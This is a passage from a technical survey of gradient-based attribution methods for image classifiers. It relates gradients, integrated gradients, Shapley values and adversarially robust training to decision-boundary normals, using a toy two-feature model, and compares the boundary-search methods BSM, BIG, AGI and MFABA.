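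Methods that remove features assign credit differently. Setting x₁ to zero moves the input to (0, 0.5) and removes the whole margin of 1.5. Setting x₂ to zero lowers the margin to 1, a loss of 0.5. The losses add up to 2, more than the margin, because they overlap. Once x₁ is zero, setting x₂ to zero has no further effect.

A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the margin over the two orders of adding the features to (0, 0). If x₁ comes first, it raises the margin from 0 to 1, and x₂ then adds 0.5. If x₂ comes first, it adds nothing, and x₁ then adds 1.5. The averages are 1.25 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂.

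| Method | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the input | 0 | 1 | not a share of the margin |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Normal at the nearest boundary point | 1 | 0 | not a share of the margin |
| IG from (0, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| IG from (0, 0) | 1.33 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| IG from (1, −1) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Occlusion to zero | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Shapley values from (0, 0) | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 |

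Occlusion and Shapley values give x₁ the most credit, which agrees with the nearest boundary, but this depends on using zero as the replacement value. Setting x₁ to zero happens to put the input on the boundary.

Ancona and colleagues found a similar difference between removing features individually and together when they deleted pixels from an image of a handwritten zero in order of attribution. Deleting pixels in occlusion's order lowered the class score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, IG's order had the larger effect. They suggest that occlusion is better at measuring each pixel alone, while IG better captures pixels that matter mainly as a group.

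### Corners and competing pieces

On the other side of the boundary, the gradient can point to a crossing that doesn't exist. At (−1, −2), the model predicts class B. The margin function is −2 and its gradient is (2, 0), so the local formula puts the crossing at (0, −2). But the function is −1 there, so the model still predicts B. The line x₁ = 0 is part of the boundary only above the corner, and (0, −2) is below the corner.

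The nearest real boundary point is the corner, (0, −1). Reaching it requires raising both features by 1, but the gradient gives x₂ no credit. The corner has no single normal, so an attribution based on the normal there must use (1, 0), (0, 1) or a combination of the two. The corner is the nearest boundary point for every input with x₁ below 0 and x₂ below −1.

*Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) describes how the nearest boundary point in a ReLU network can move onto a corner or edge where pieces meet, or jump from one flat piece to another. In the example, the jump happens along the line x₁ = x₂ + 1. For the input (1.49, 0.5), the nearest boundary point is (0, 0.5), but for (1.51, 0.5) it is (1.51, −1). These two almost identical inputs have the same gradient, but the normals at their nearest boundary points are perpendicular. Using the nearest normal instead of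 the gradient moves such jumps without removing them.

When several pieces are nearby, an input's distance from one is also a poor guide to its distance from the others. Moving from (1, 0.5) to (1, −1) keeps the input at a distance of 1 from the piece along x₁ = 0 but brings it to the other piece. Black and colleagues prove that this can happen in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They were studying counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that receive a desired label, such as a loan application changed so that the model approves it.

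On tabular data, Black and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals kept their labels after the network was retrained with a different random seed or a slightly different training set. In the worst case, 94% changed labels. The distance between a counterfactual and the original input explained only about 5% of the variation in these failures in most cases. An attribution based on one boundary crossing may therefore reflect a particular training run, although the study tested labels and not attributions.

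### Curvature

The gradient at an input is perpendicular to the surface of constant output that passes through it, so its direction changes quickly where that surface bends sharply. This applies to the decision boundary, where the margin is zero, and to surfaces where an output has some other constant value. In the example, (1, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.6) both have a margin of 1.5, but their gradients are (0, 1) and (2, 0) because they are on opposite sides of a corner in the surface where the margin is 1.5.

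Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, used this effect to make a photograph's heatmap match that of another image. They changed the photograph by hardly visible amounts, and the network's output stayed nearly constant. For example, an altered photograph of a dog produced the heatmap of a cat. They tested six attribution methods on an ImageNet network, with 100 randomly selected images for each. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was about 0.001. They trace the effect to the high curvature of surfaces of constant output.

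These experiments concern heatmaps, not the nearest decision boundary, which a manipulation may leave unchanged. In the example, the normal at the nearest boundary point is (1, 0) for both inputs.

Rounding off the corner makes the gradient change gradually. Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with a softplus function, (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz)), where a larger β means a sharper bend. In the example, this turns the minimum into a soft minimum:

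m_β(x₁, x₂) = −(1/β) ln(e^(−2βx₁) + e^(−β(x₂ + 1)))

The gradient is (2p, 1 − p), where p = 1/(1 + e^(β(2x₁ − x₂ − 1))), so it is a weighted average of the two regions' gradients. At (1, 0.5), p is about 0.12 for β = 4 and 0.38 for β = 1. The last column of the table gives the angle between the gradient and the normal to the same model's boundary at the nearest point.

| Margin | Gradient at (1, 0.5) | Nearest boundary point | Distance | Angle |
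|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original minimum | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 1 | 90° |
| Soft minimum, β = 4 | (0.24, 0.88) | about (0, 0.5) | 1.00 | 75° |
| Soft minimum, β = 1 | (0.76, 0.62) | (0.15, 0.35) | 0.86 | 30° |

Smoothing brings the gradient closer to the normal, but it also moves the boundary. With β = 1, the margin at the input falls from 1.5 to 1.03, and the point on the boundary where the two formulas are equal moves from (0, −1) to about (0.35, −0.31). The smoothed model predicts B for some inputs that the original model assigned to A, so part of the better agreement comes from explaining a different classifier. With β = 4, the boundary near this input hardly moves, but the gradient still mostly credits x₂.

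SmoothGrad has a similar effect without replacing the ReLU. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, about a third of the samples land in the other region, and the average gradient is about (0.65, 0.67).

### More than two classes

With more than two classes, the gradient of one class score generally isn't a boundary normal, even in a linear model. The same margin function arises if three classes have the scores

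- s_A = 2x₁ + x₂
- s_B = x₂
- s_C = 2x₁ − 1

Class A's score exceeds B's by 2x₁ and C's by x₂ + 1, so its margin is again the smaller of the two. All three scores are now equal at the corner. The gradient of s_A is (2, 1) everywhere, which isn't perpendicular to either piece of A's boundary.

As in the beagle and foxhound example, the normal is the gradient of the difference between two class scores. For A and B this is (2, 1) − (0, 1) = (2, 0), and for A and C it is (2, 1) − (2, 0) = (0, 1). In a deep network, the same rule applies at a boundary point x′ where classes c and k tie for the highest score:

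normal = ∇s_c(x′) − ∇s_k(x′)

The rule requires both gradients to exist and to differ.

At (1, 0.5), the scores are 2.5, 0.5 and 1, so C is the runner-up. But the nearest boundary is with B, at a distance of 2/2 = 1, compared with 1.5/1 = 1.5 for C. DeepFool, the search by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, would therefore step towards B. The gradient of the margin over the runner-up is instead normal to the boundary with C, so subtracting the runner-up's score does not guarantee the normal to the nearest boundary.

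The difference matters for attribution methods that search for a boundary point and then use the gradient of a single score there. Wang and colleagues define their boundary-based saliency map as the gradient of the original class's score at the nearest boundary point. With two classes and one score, this gradient is normal to the boundary. In the three-class model, the gradient at (0, 0.5) is (2, 1), about 27 degrees from the true normal. Their experiments used image classifiers with many classes, so their maps can include evidence that supports both the original class and its rival.

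Srinivas and Fleuret showed that shared evidence can be arbitrary. Subtracting 2x₁ + x₂ from all three scores makes the gradient of s_A zero everywhere without changing any prediction. The soccer-ball demonstration from *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* distorted the Grad-CAM heatmaps computed from class scores but not those computed from the softmax outputs.

*DiffGradCAM* (2025) removes shared evidence by subtracting a summary of the other classes' scores before computing a Grad-CAM heatmap. The summary can be their mean, their maximum, or the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. The last of these gives the most weight to the highest-scoring other class. Applied to the input features of the three-class model at (1, 0.5), the three summaries give gradients of (1, 0.5), (0, 1) and (0.76, 0.62), respectively. None is parallel to the normal of the nearest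 boundary, (1, 0), because none of the summaries accounts for the distance to each boundary.

The third result equals the soft minimum's gradient for β = 1 because the two functions are identical. Both are the log-odds of class A against all the other classes combined. They equal zero when A's probability is one half, but with three classes A can win with a lower probability. At the three-way tie, its probability is one third. The softened boundary therefore lies inside A's original region.

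Users often have a particular rival class in mind, and the nearest boundary may then be the wrong one to explain. Visser and colleagues compared the beagle not only with the foxhound but also with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with the beagle less often. Several concepts raised the beagle score while barely changing the ridgeback score or slightly lowering it. More concepts therefore received substantial positive credit than in the foxhound comparison, although both comparisons used the same set of beagle concepts.

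## Smooth boundaries and robustly trained models

The gradient at an input is a better guide to the nearby decision boundary if it changes slowly on the way there. Adversarial training appears to produce such gradients. At each step, a program alters the training images within a limit ε to raise the loss J as much as it can, usually with PGD, and then adjusts the network to classify the altered images correctly. This minimises the average over the training data of

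max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(x + δ)

ℓ2 training limits the length of the displacement δ, and ℓ∞ training limits the largest change in any pixel value. Researchers call the resulting networks robust because an attack has to move an image farther to change its label.

In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues noticed that the plain gradients of robust networks follow structures in the input image, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be right.

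### Gradients that resemble the image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, start from the linear case. They define the alignment between an image and its gradient as

α(x) = |x · ∇S(x)| / ‖∇S(x)‖

For images of a given length, this alignment is largest when the gradient is proportional to the image or its negative. In a two-class linear model without a constant, the alignment equals the distance to the boundary, so moving the boundary away from the images makes the gradient look more like them. For example, without its constant of −5, the earlier two-feature model gives (4, 2) a score of 20, so the distance and the alignment are both 20/5 = 4. With the constant, the distance is 3 but the alignment is still 4, so the two are less closely related.

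To test this on deep networks, Etmann and colleagues penalised the length of the loss gradient during training, which also makes networks more robust. They trained 16 networks on handwritten digits and fine-tuned a 50-layer ImageNet network at seven penalty strengths. The median alignment rose with the median distance to the boundary on ImageNet, while on the digits it rose and then levelled off.

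Within a single network, an image's distance to the decision boundary and its alignment with the saliency map were strongly correlated across digits but showed no visible correlation across ImageNet photographs. The account therefore fits differences between ImageNet networks better than differences between photographs. Etmann and colleagues attribute the missing correlation to the ImageNet networks being far from linear. They also warn against equating alignment with interpretability, since alignment depends on how the pixel values are coded.

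### Robust features and sparser weights

To explain the effect, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) propose that ordinary networks rely partly on patterns that predict the label well but that an imperceptible change can reverse. In Wang and colleagues' summary of this explanation, robust networks do not use these patterns, so their attributions fall on visibly relevant parts of the image.

Recent evidence for this is mostly indirect. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that adversarial fine-tuning brought CLIP and DINO image models closer to human judgements of which images look alike. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) compares gradients from several face-recognition models. The gradients from the adversarially trained models traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. The plots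 use normalised gradients, so the difference is not just in their length, but they follow a single attack trajectory.

Salvatore and colleagues found less agreement with natural images. They compared the main directions in which natural images vary with those in which the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class vary. The overlap was at chance level for ordinary networks and only slightly above it for the most robust ones. This result describes the whole set of inputs assigned to a class, not the gradient at one photograph, but it counts against the idea that robust networks respond only to natural features.

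Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, trace cleaner attributions to smaller weights on weak features, and prove this for one-layer models. Let the label y be 1 or −1 and let the loss fall as y(w·x) rises. The worst ℓ∞ change moves every feature by ε against the correct answer:

δᵢ = −y · sign(wᵢ) · ε

A worst-case perturbation of up to ε per feature lowers y(w·x) by ε Σ|wᵢ|, so every non-zero weight adds to the loss in margin. A weight on a feature that predicts the label well can still raise y(w·x) by more than the perturbation lowers it. Suppose a feature is centred between the classes and independent of the other features given the label. If its average value of yxᵢ is smaller than ε in size, an adversarial training step shrinks its weight on average. In a one-layer model, a feature's IG attribution is proportional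 to wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so sparse weights produce sparse attributions.

Chalasani and colleagues conclude from their experiments that sparse attributions in deep networks do not necessarily come from sparse weights. They compared adversarial training with ordinary training plus a penalty on the sum of absolute weights. They measured the sparseness of IG attributions with the Gini index, which runs from 0 to 1 and does not change if all attributions shrink by the same factor. On two tabular data sets, where the models were linear before the final output function, adversarial training raised the index by 0.06 and 0.17, and the penalty raised it by 0.06 and 0.15. But on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised it by 0.081 and the penalty by only 0.022, although the penalty reduced accuracy more.

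### Ignoring unnatural changes

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) argue in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that robust networks become insensitive mainly to steps away from the data manifold, the thin surface in input space where natural images lie. Small steps along this surface lead to other plausible images, while steps away from it add unnatural noise.

For small steps, this is equivalent to the gradient lying along the surface. A small random step u changes the output f by about ∇f·u. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, the squared change averages σ²‖∇f‖². Steps perpendicular to the surface contribute σ² times the squared length of the gradient's perpendicular part. If those steps barely change the output, the gradient must be almost parallel to the surface.

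Srinivas and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods and strengths of robust training. As the strength increased, sensitivity to steps off the surface fell first, and sensitivity along the surface fell later, together with accuracy. The researchers also compared the networks' gradients with a generative model's estimate of how to make each image more typical of its class. The similarity peaked at intermediate robustness and then declined, so training for more robustness does not always give cleaner gradients.

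### Gradients that match the boundary

Wang and colleagues propose that heatmaps from robust networks look cleaner because the gradient at the input is closer to the normal at the nearest boundary point. Their Proposition 1 gives a condition for this. Let G(x) be the gradient at the input, x′ the nearest boundary point and r the distance between them. Suppose the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance from x:

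‖G(z) − G(x)‖ ≤ λ‖z − x‖ for every z within some distance of x that is at least r

Then the normal n at x′ satisfies ‖n − G(x)‖ ≤ λr. The proof takes three steps:

1. The point x′ is at distance r, so the condition applies to it.
2. Setting z = x′ gives ‖G(x′) − G(x)‖ ≤ λr.
3. The gradient at a smooth boundary point is normal to the boundary, so n = G(x′), which gives the result.

Step 3 holds if G is the gradient of the margin between the two tied classes, but not in general if G is the gradient of a single class score, which is what Wang and colleagues use. Using the margin would repair the proof, but the problem also affects their measurements.

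The normal in the proposition keeps the gradient's length, so the bound applies to the difference between the two vectors, not to the angle between them. If λr is smaller than ‖n‖, the angle θ is less than 90 degrees and satisfies sin θ ≤ λr/‖n‖. A small difference therefore implies similar directions only if it is small relative to the normal's length.

Sharp corners can make the bound too loose to be useful. For the margin min(2x₁, x₂ + 1) at (1, 0.5), the gradient jumps from (0, 1) to (2, 0) at a distance of 0.22. This jump has length 2.24, so λ has to be 10. The boundary is 1 away, so the bound is 10, while the true gap is 2.24. Replacing the minimum with a soft minimum with β = 1 lowers λ to at most 1.25 and the bound to about 1.1, for a true gap of 0.81.

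Robust training also increases r, which loosens the bound. In Wang and colleagues' boundary searches on ImageNet, the average distance to the boundary was 0.548 for a standard ResNet-50 and 2.617 after ℓ2 training with ε = 3. For the bound to tighten, λ has to fall by a factor of more than about 4.8.

Their Theorem 1 concerns randomised smoothing, which averages a model's behaviour over Gaussian noise added to the input. For the one-layer network ReLU(w·x), it bounds the difference between the smoothed model's gradients at the input and at the nearest adversarial example. If the gradient's length stays above some positive value between the two points, the bound is proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

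This theorem has a very narrow scope because the gradient of ReLU(w·x) is always a multiple of w, with or without smoothing, so only its length can differ between the two points. The proof replaces the distance to the boundary with a lower bound where it needs an upper bound, so the stated rate does not follow. For two fixed points, a direct calculation gives a bound of about 0.4‖w‖·‖x − x′‖/σ, but the nearest boundary point can move as σ changes. The 2022 version of the paper claims only that the bound decreases as σ grows.

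Wang and colleagues tested the idea on a smoothed ResNet-50 with 500 images and 50 noise samples per image. The difference between the SmoothGrad attributions for an input and its adversarial example shrank as the noise increased. Smoothing can also shorten gradients, so the smaller difference does not show that their directions became more similar.

### The measured gap

The experiment on unsmoothed networks used 1,500 correctly classified ImageNet photographs to compare standard attributions with versions based on a point on the decision boundary. One version takes the gradient at that point, and the other uses the point as the baseline for integrated gradients. The table gives the average length of the difference between the standard attribution vector and its boundary-based counterpart.

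| Comparison | Standard | ℓ2, ε = 3 | ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the input and at the boundary point | 8.48 | 0.41 | 2.25 | 1.61 |
| IG from zero and from the boundary point | 17.07 | 0.69 | 1.74 | 1.45 |

On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, ℓ2 training with ε = 0.5 reduced the first gap from 59.96 to 1.23 and the second from 31.22 to 2.73.

These large reductions do not establish better alignment, because Wang and colleagues do not report normalising the vectors. In the two-feature model, IG gives (12, 8) from zero and (5.4, 9.6) from the nearest boundary point, a gap of 6.8. Dividing the weights and the constant by ten reduces the gap to 0.68 without changing the boundary or any prediction. The gradient is normal to the boundary in both cases, so the IG gap can be large even when alignment is perfect.

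The distances to the boundary roughly indicate how much the gradients shrank. In linear models with equal margins, a 4.8-fold increase in distance implies gradients 4.8 times shorter. That shrinkage would explain only part of the 21-fold reduction in the first gap, but the robust network may also have smaller margins, which would imply even shorter gradients. Measuring the angles would separate the two effects.

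The search for boundary points adds uncertainty. It succeeded on about 72% of images for the standard network and 74% for the ℓ2-trained one. When it failed, it returned the last point PGD had reached, which was still on the original side of the boundary.

Using class scores is a problem for robust networks too. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) argues that adversarial training prevents arbitrary changes to a classifier's gradients because the adversarial loss depends on those gradients. This argument holds for the gradients of probabilities and margins, but not for the part that all the class scores share, which the adversarial loss does not constrain either.

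Wang and colleagues also tested whether a smaller gap goes with better localisation in the standard ResNet-50. They correlated the negative of the gap with four measures based on boxes that people had drawn around the objects:

| Measure for the standard attribution | Gradient | IG |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the box and the pixels with positive attribution | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Share of all positive attribution inside the box | 0.46 | 0.30 |
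| Share of attribution inside the box that is positive | −0.19 | 0.20 |
| Concentration of attribution around its centre | 0.07 | −0.03 |

Even the highest correlation, 0.46, accounts for only about 21% of the variation between images. Images with short gradients tend to have small gaps, so gradient length could also influence these results. They moderately support a link with two of the measures, but they don't show that boundary alignment explains clean heatmaps in general.

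### Curvature and manipulated heatmaps

Slowly changing gradients also make heatmaps harder to manipulate. To give a photograph the heatmap of another image, Dombrowski and colleagues searched for a small displacement δ that minimises

‖h(x + δ) − h_target‖² + γ‖S(x + δ) − S(x)‖²

Here h is the heatmap, S is the network's output, and γ sets the importance of keeping the output constant. When the heatmap is a plain gradient, following the slope of the first term requires second derivatives, which are zero inside every linear region of a ReLU network. The search therefore used a softplus version of the network, and the resulting images were tested on the original. This approach worked on four network designs.

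They prove a limit for softplus networks. Take two nearby points with the same output, and let d be the distance between them along the surface of constant output. If the gradient's length stays above a positive value c there, its direction, as a vector of length one, changes by at most

κd ≤ βCd

where κ is the largest curvature of the surface and C depends on the weights and c. A smaller β gives a smoother surface and a tighter limit. Two images can look nearly identical and still be far apart along a strongly curved surface, which leaves room for very different heatmaps.

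Unlike Proposition 1, this theorem limits a change in direction, so shorter gradients do not affect it. But it compares points with the same output, while the input and the decision boundary have different margins, so it does not limit the angle between the gradient and the boundary normal.

Computing the heatmap with softplus units and β around 1 largely undid the manipulation. Dombrowski and colleagues also attacked the smoothed method directly, and the resulting heatmaps resembled the targets less than before. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed a separate gradient for each noisy copy of the input, and it typically uses 10 to 50 copies.

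Smoothing the heatmap does not protect against someone who can change the model. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses the fact that a function's values on the data manifold do not determine its derivatives perpendicular to the manifold. A dishonest developer can therefore train a model that gives the same answers as the original on natural images but has very different gradients.

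### Which model a smooth heatmap explains

SmoothGrad heatmaps and heatmaps computed with softplus units in place of ReLUs both describe a smoothed model rather than the one that makes the predictions. A smoothed gradient is a suitable explanation if the system classifies images by averaging over noisy copies. Otherwise, it may leave out sharp changes that affect the decision.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the gradients of the original and smoothed models, summed over the data. The smoothed model is often only implicit, so they estimate the gap from how much a method changes the average spatial frequency of the heatmap. They rank the pixels first, which makes the result independent of the gradient's size.

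On a ReLU network trained on ten ImageNet classes, plain gradients had an average frequency of 0.390 (in units of 1/10,000), and SmoothGrad changed it by 0.104. A second network, trained with softplus units from the start, had a plain-gradient frequency of 0.202, and SmoothGrad changed it by only 0.005. Its gradients were already smooth, so explaining it required little further smoothing.

The estimate cannot distinguish between heatmaps that highlight different pixels but have the same average frequency. For example, IG changed the frequency by only 0.007 on the ReLU network, but its attributions may still differ considerably from the gradient's. Mehrpanah and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that SmoothGrad removes fine detail from the ReLU network's gradients, but weaker evidence that methods that barely change the frequency are faithful.

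Training with softplus units or adversarial examples avoids this substitution, because the smooth gradient belongs to the network that makes the predictions. But that network can classify inputs differently from a standard one. When Wang and colleagues drew heatmaps for the standard and ℓ2-trained ResNet-50s, they had to replace one of their two example photographs because the robust network misclassified it.

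## Attribution computed from a boundary search

Kavak and Wachinger describe every path method, including integrated gradients (IG), by its baseline and path. A boundary search can supply both, with the point it reaches where the predicted class has changed as the baseline and the route it follows to that point as the path.

Boundary-based saliency maps (BSM) and boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG) take only the endpoint from the search. Adversarial gradient integration (AGI) and More Faithful and Accelerated Boundary-based Attribution (MFABA) add up gradients along the search path. All four methods include the boundary search in the attribution computation, but experiments are needed to show whether this gives better attributions.

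### BSM: the gradient at the nearest crossing

Wang and colleagues designed BSM for networks in which the gradient at the input is a poor guide to the nearby boundary. Given a network, an image and a set of search algorithms, BSM takes two steps:

1. Run each search from the image, and keep the closest point where the predicted class differs from the original one.
2. Compute the gradient of the original class's score at that point.

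The output is a sensitivity for each pixel value, as in an ordinary saliency map, so the values are not shares of a total. The gradient needs only one backward pass, so the search takes almost all of the computation. For a standard ImageNet network, Wang and colleagues ran PGD with seven distance limits, then Carlini–Wagner and AutoPGD, with up to 100 steps per run.

How much the extra searches helped depended on the network. Adding Carlini–Wagner cut the average distance to the crossing from 0.412 to 0.120 on a standard CIFAR-10 network, but only from 0.549 to 0.548 on the standard ImageNet network. AutoPGD did not shorten the average distance on any of the six networks. With PGD alone, BSM would have used points that were, on average, more than three times as far away on the standard CIFAR-10 network, possibly on different pieces of the boundary.

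### BIG: integrated gradients from the crossing

The nearest crossing lies on only one piece of the boundary, and even a small network can have many pieces near an input. BIG therefore collects gradients between the crossing and the input:

1. Find the closest crossing x′, as for BSM.
2. Compute IG for the original class's score, with x′ as the baseline.

The attributions add up to the score at the input minus the score at the crossing. Wang and colleagues used 20 points on the line from the crossing to the input, so BIG needs about 20 gradients in addition to the search. IG from a black image follows a much longer line, which can pass through linear regions that have little to do with the decision.

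Starting from the nearest boundary point also affects the signs of the attributions. In a linear model, the shortest path from the input to the boundary runs opposite to the weight vector, so BIG gives feature i an attribution proportional to wᵢ², which is never negative. For example, the earlier two-feature model, with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, gives the input (4, −1) a score of 3. IG from zero gives the features attributions of 12 and −4, because the negative value of x₂ lowers the score. The nearest boundary point is (3.64, −1.48), and BIG's attributions from there are 1.08 and 1.92. BIG gives x₂ the larger attribution because a small change to x₂ would do more to reverse the decision than the same change to x₁.

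### AGI: searches towards several classes

Pan, Li and Zhu, in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, treat a classification as a series of choices against other classes. Recognising a koala means telling it apart from a polecat, a roll of toilet tissue and every other class the network knows. AGI takes a network and an image, and explains the choice against a sample of these classes:

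1. Choose k other classes at random.
2. For each chosen class i, start at the image and change every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the probability of class i.
3. At each step, multiply the gradient of the original class's probability by the movement of each pixel, and subtract the product from that pixel's total.
4. Stop when the network predicts class i or the search reaches its maximum number of steps.
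5. Add up the totals from all k searches.

For ImageNet, Pan and colleagues used 20 classes, steps of 0.05 and at most 20 steps per class. Each step computes one gradient for the original class and one for the target class, so an image can require 800 gradients. The computation took about 15 seconds per image on an Nvidia GTX 1080 graphics card. Running the searches in parallel reduced the time to less than one second.

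The use of several classes rests on an identity. Because the class probabilities always sum to one, their gradients sum to zero, so the gradient for the original class t is

∇pₜ(x) = −Σ ∇pᵢ(x), summed over all other classes i

The identity is exact at any single input. Pan and colleagues also assume that the sum of the attributions from all the searches explains the classification as a whole. This does not follow from the identity, because each search visits different points.

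They also give a reason for following the route instead of a straight line. The network's last layer is usually linear in the features from the previous layer, so the steepest route in feature space is straight, and they argue that following gradients in input space traces this route. But if w is the steepest direction in feature space and J contains the derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels, the gradient in input space is Jᵀw, and a small step along it moves the features by a multiple of JJᵀw. This is generally not parallel to w, and using only the signs of the gradient bends the route further. The route is therefore a sensible way to reach another class, but not necessarily the shortest one in feature space.

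The totals for single classes can be informative on their own. For a photograph of a koala on a tree, the search towards "toilet tissue" assigned attribution only to the animal, while the search towards "polecat" also assigned it to the trunk. Pan and colleagues suggest that the trunk helps because polecats do not live in trees.

### MFABA: one search until the class changes

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MFABA*, reduce the computation by running one untargeted search and reusing its gradients. Given a network, an image and its label, the method works as follows:

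1. Compute the gradient of the training loss at the current point and save it.
2. Take a step that raises the loss.
3. Repeat until the predicted class changes or the search reaches its limit, which was 50 steps in the experiments.
4. Compute the gradient at the last point.
5. For each step, multiply each pixel's movement by the average of its gradients at the two ends of the step, and add up the products.

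The "smooth" version moves every pixel by the same amount, using only the sign of the gradient. The "sharp" version moves along the gradient itself, scaled to length one, so pixels with larger gradients move further. A search typically takes 3 to 10 steps, and each step needs one gradient. According to Zhu and colleagues, IG usually needs 30 to 200 gradients.

Zhu and colleagues derive step 5 from a second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss L using its slope and curvature. Let Δⱼ = xⱼ₊₁ − xⱼ be one step of the search, gⱼ the gradient at xⱼ, and Hⱼ the matrix of second derivatives there. Then

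L(xⱼ₊₁) − L(xⱼ) ≈ gⱼ·Δⱼ + ½ Δⱼᵀ Hⱼ Δⱼ

Computing Hⱼ would be expensive. But HⱼΔⱼ is approximately the change in the gradient over the step, gⱼ₊₁ − gⱼ, and the search has already computed both gradients. Substituting this gives

L(xⱼ₊₁) − L(xⱼ) ≈ gⱼ·Δⱼ + ½ (gⱼ₊₁ − gⱼ)·Δⱼ = ½ (gⱼ + gⱼ₊₁)·Δⱼ

Adding up all the steps and keeping the features separate gives feature i the attribution

Aᵢ = Σⱼ ½ (gⱼ,ᵢ + gⱼ₊₁,ᵢ) · (xⱼ₊₁,ᵢ − xⱼ,ᵢ)

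This sum is the trapezoidal rule, a standard way to approximate an integral, applied to the gradient along the search route. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) use the same sum for a different path in *FRInGe* and call it the trapezoidal rule. MFABA is therefore a path method like AGI, and its second-order term makes the numerical integration more accurate without adding a new kind of information about the model.

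The gain in accuracy can still matter when there are few steps. For L = x² and a single step from 1 to 2, the loss rises by 3. The gradient at the start gives an estimate of 2, while the average of the gradients at the two ends, 2 and 4, gives exactly 3. On CIFAR-100, Zhu and colleagues report a 4.2% error in the total for MFABA, against 10.2% with only the first gradient of each step. On ImageNet, the errors were 1.2% and 2.1% respectively.

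MFABA's published pseudocode puts a minus sign in front of the sum. This is correct for gradients of the class probability, which falls along the route, but it would reverse every attribution computed from gradients of the loss.

### Why raw class scores can mislead

Zhu and colleagues explain softmax outputs rather than class scores because a class's score can rise even when the prediction changes to another class. In their example, a search changes the scores of classes A, B and C from (0.4, 0.5, 0.55) to (0.5, 0.65, 0.6). The prediction changes from C to B, but C's score rises by 0.05. If IG starts at the crossing and explains C's score, its attributions add up to −0.05, which would suggest that the original image was worse evidence for C than the image the network assigned to B.

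Softmax corrects the sign in this case. The probability of C falls from 0.356 to 0.338, so the attributions add up to about 0.017. But with more than two classes, a class can lose the decision even though its probability rises. This would happen to the first class if the probabilities changed from (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) to (0.45, 0.50, 0.05).

The margin avoids the problem because it is positive at the input and zero or negative once the class changes. In Zhu and colleagues' example, C's margin falls from 0.05 to −0.05, and its attributions add up to 0.10. The margin would also help BSM and BIG, since both use raw class scores.

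### The four methods on one input

The earlier three-class model can show how the searches affect the credit. Its scores are s_A = 2x₁ + x₂, s_B = x₂ and s_C = 2x₁ − 1, and it assigns the input (1, 0.5) to class A. The input is at a distance of 1 from the boundary with B, x₁ = 0, and 1.5 from the boundary with C, x₂ = −1.

The table shows every method applied to the softmax probability of A, which is 0.74 at the input. The values are for the case where BSM and BIG find the nearest crossing and AGI and MFABA take very small signed steps.

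| Method | Search ends at | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSM | (0, 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.05 | not a share of the probability |
| BIG | (0, 0.5) | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |
| AGI, towards B only | (0, 1.5) | 0.32 | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| AGI, towards C only | (2.5, −1) | −0.06 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| AGI, both classes | both points | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| MFABA, smooth | (0, −0.5) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

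BIG attributes everything to x₁ because only x₁ changes on the way to the nearest crossing. AGI also uses the boundary with C, so the two features receive almost equal attributions. Its total of 0.49 is the sum of two drops in probability, and with 20 classes the total could easily exceed the original probability.

Some of the credit comes from the signed steps. On the way to B, the search raises x₂ as fast as it lowers x₁, although changing x₂ does not bring the input closer to that boundary. This is why x₂ gets negative credit there. MFABA lowers both features at the same rate and gives x₁ about twice as much credit as x₂.

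### The axioms depend on the search

For any fixed boundary point, BIG has the properties that Sarpong and Commey list for straight-line IG. But the boundary point comes from a search, and it can change when the model or the search changes. The table below assumes exact integration and a search that uses only the network's outputs and input gradients, with the same random choices each time.

| Property | BSM | BIG | AGI | MFABA |
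|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Implementation invariance | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Completeness | no | yes, relative to the crossing | yes, relative to all the end points | yes, relative to the end point |
| Linearity | only if the crossing stays fixed | only if the crossing stays fixed | only if the routes stay fixed | only if the route stays fixed |
| Symmetry | if the features are equal at the crossing | if the features are equal at the crossing | not in general | not in general |

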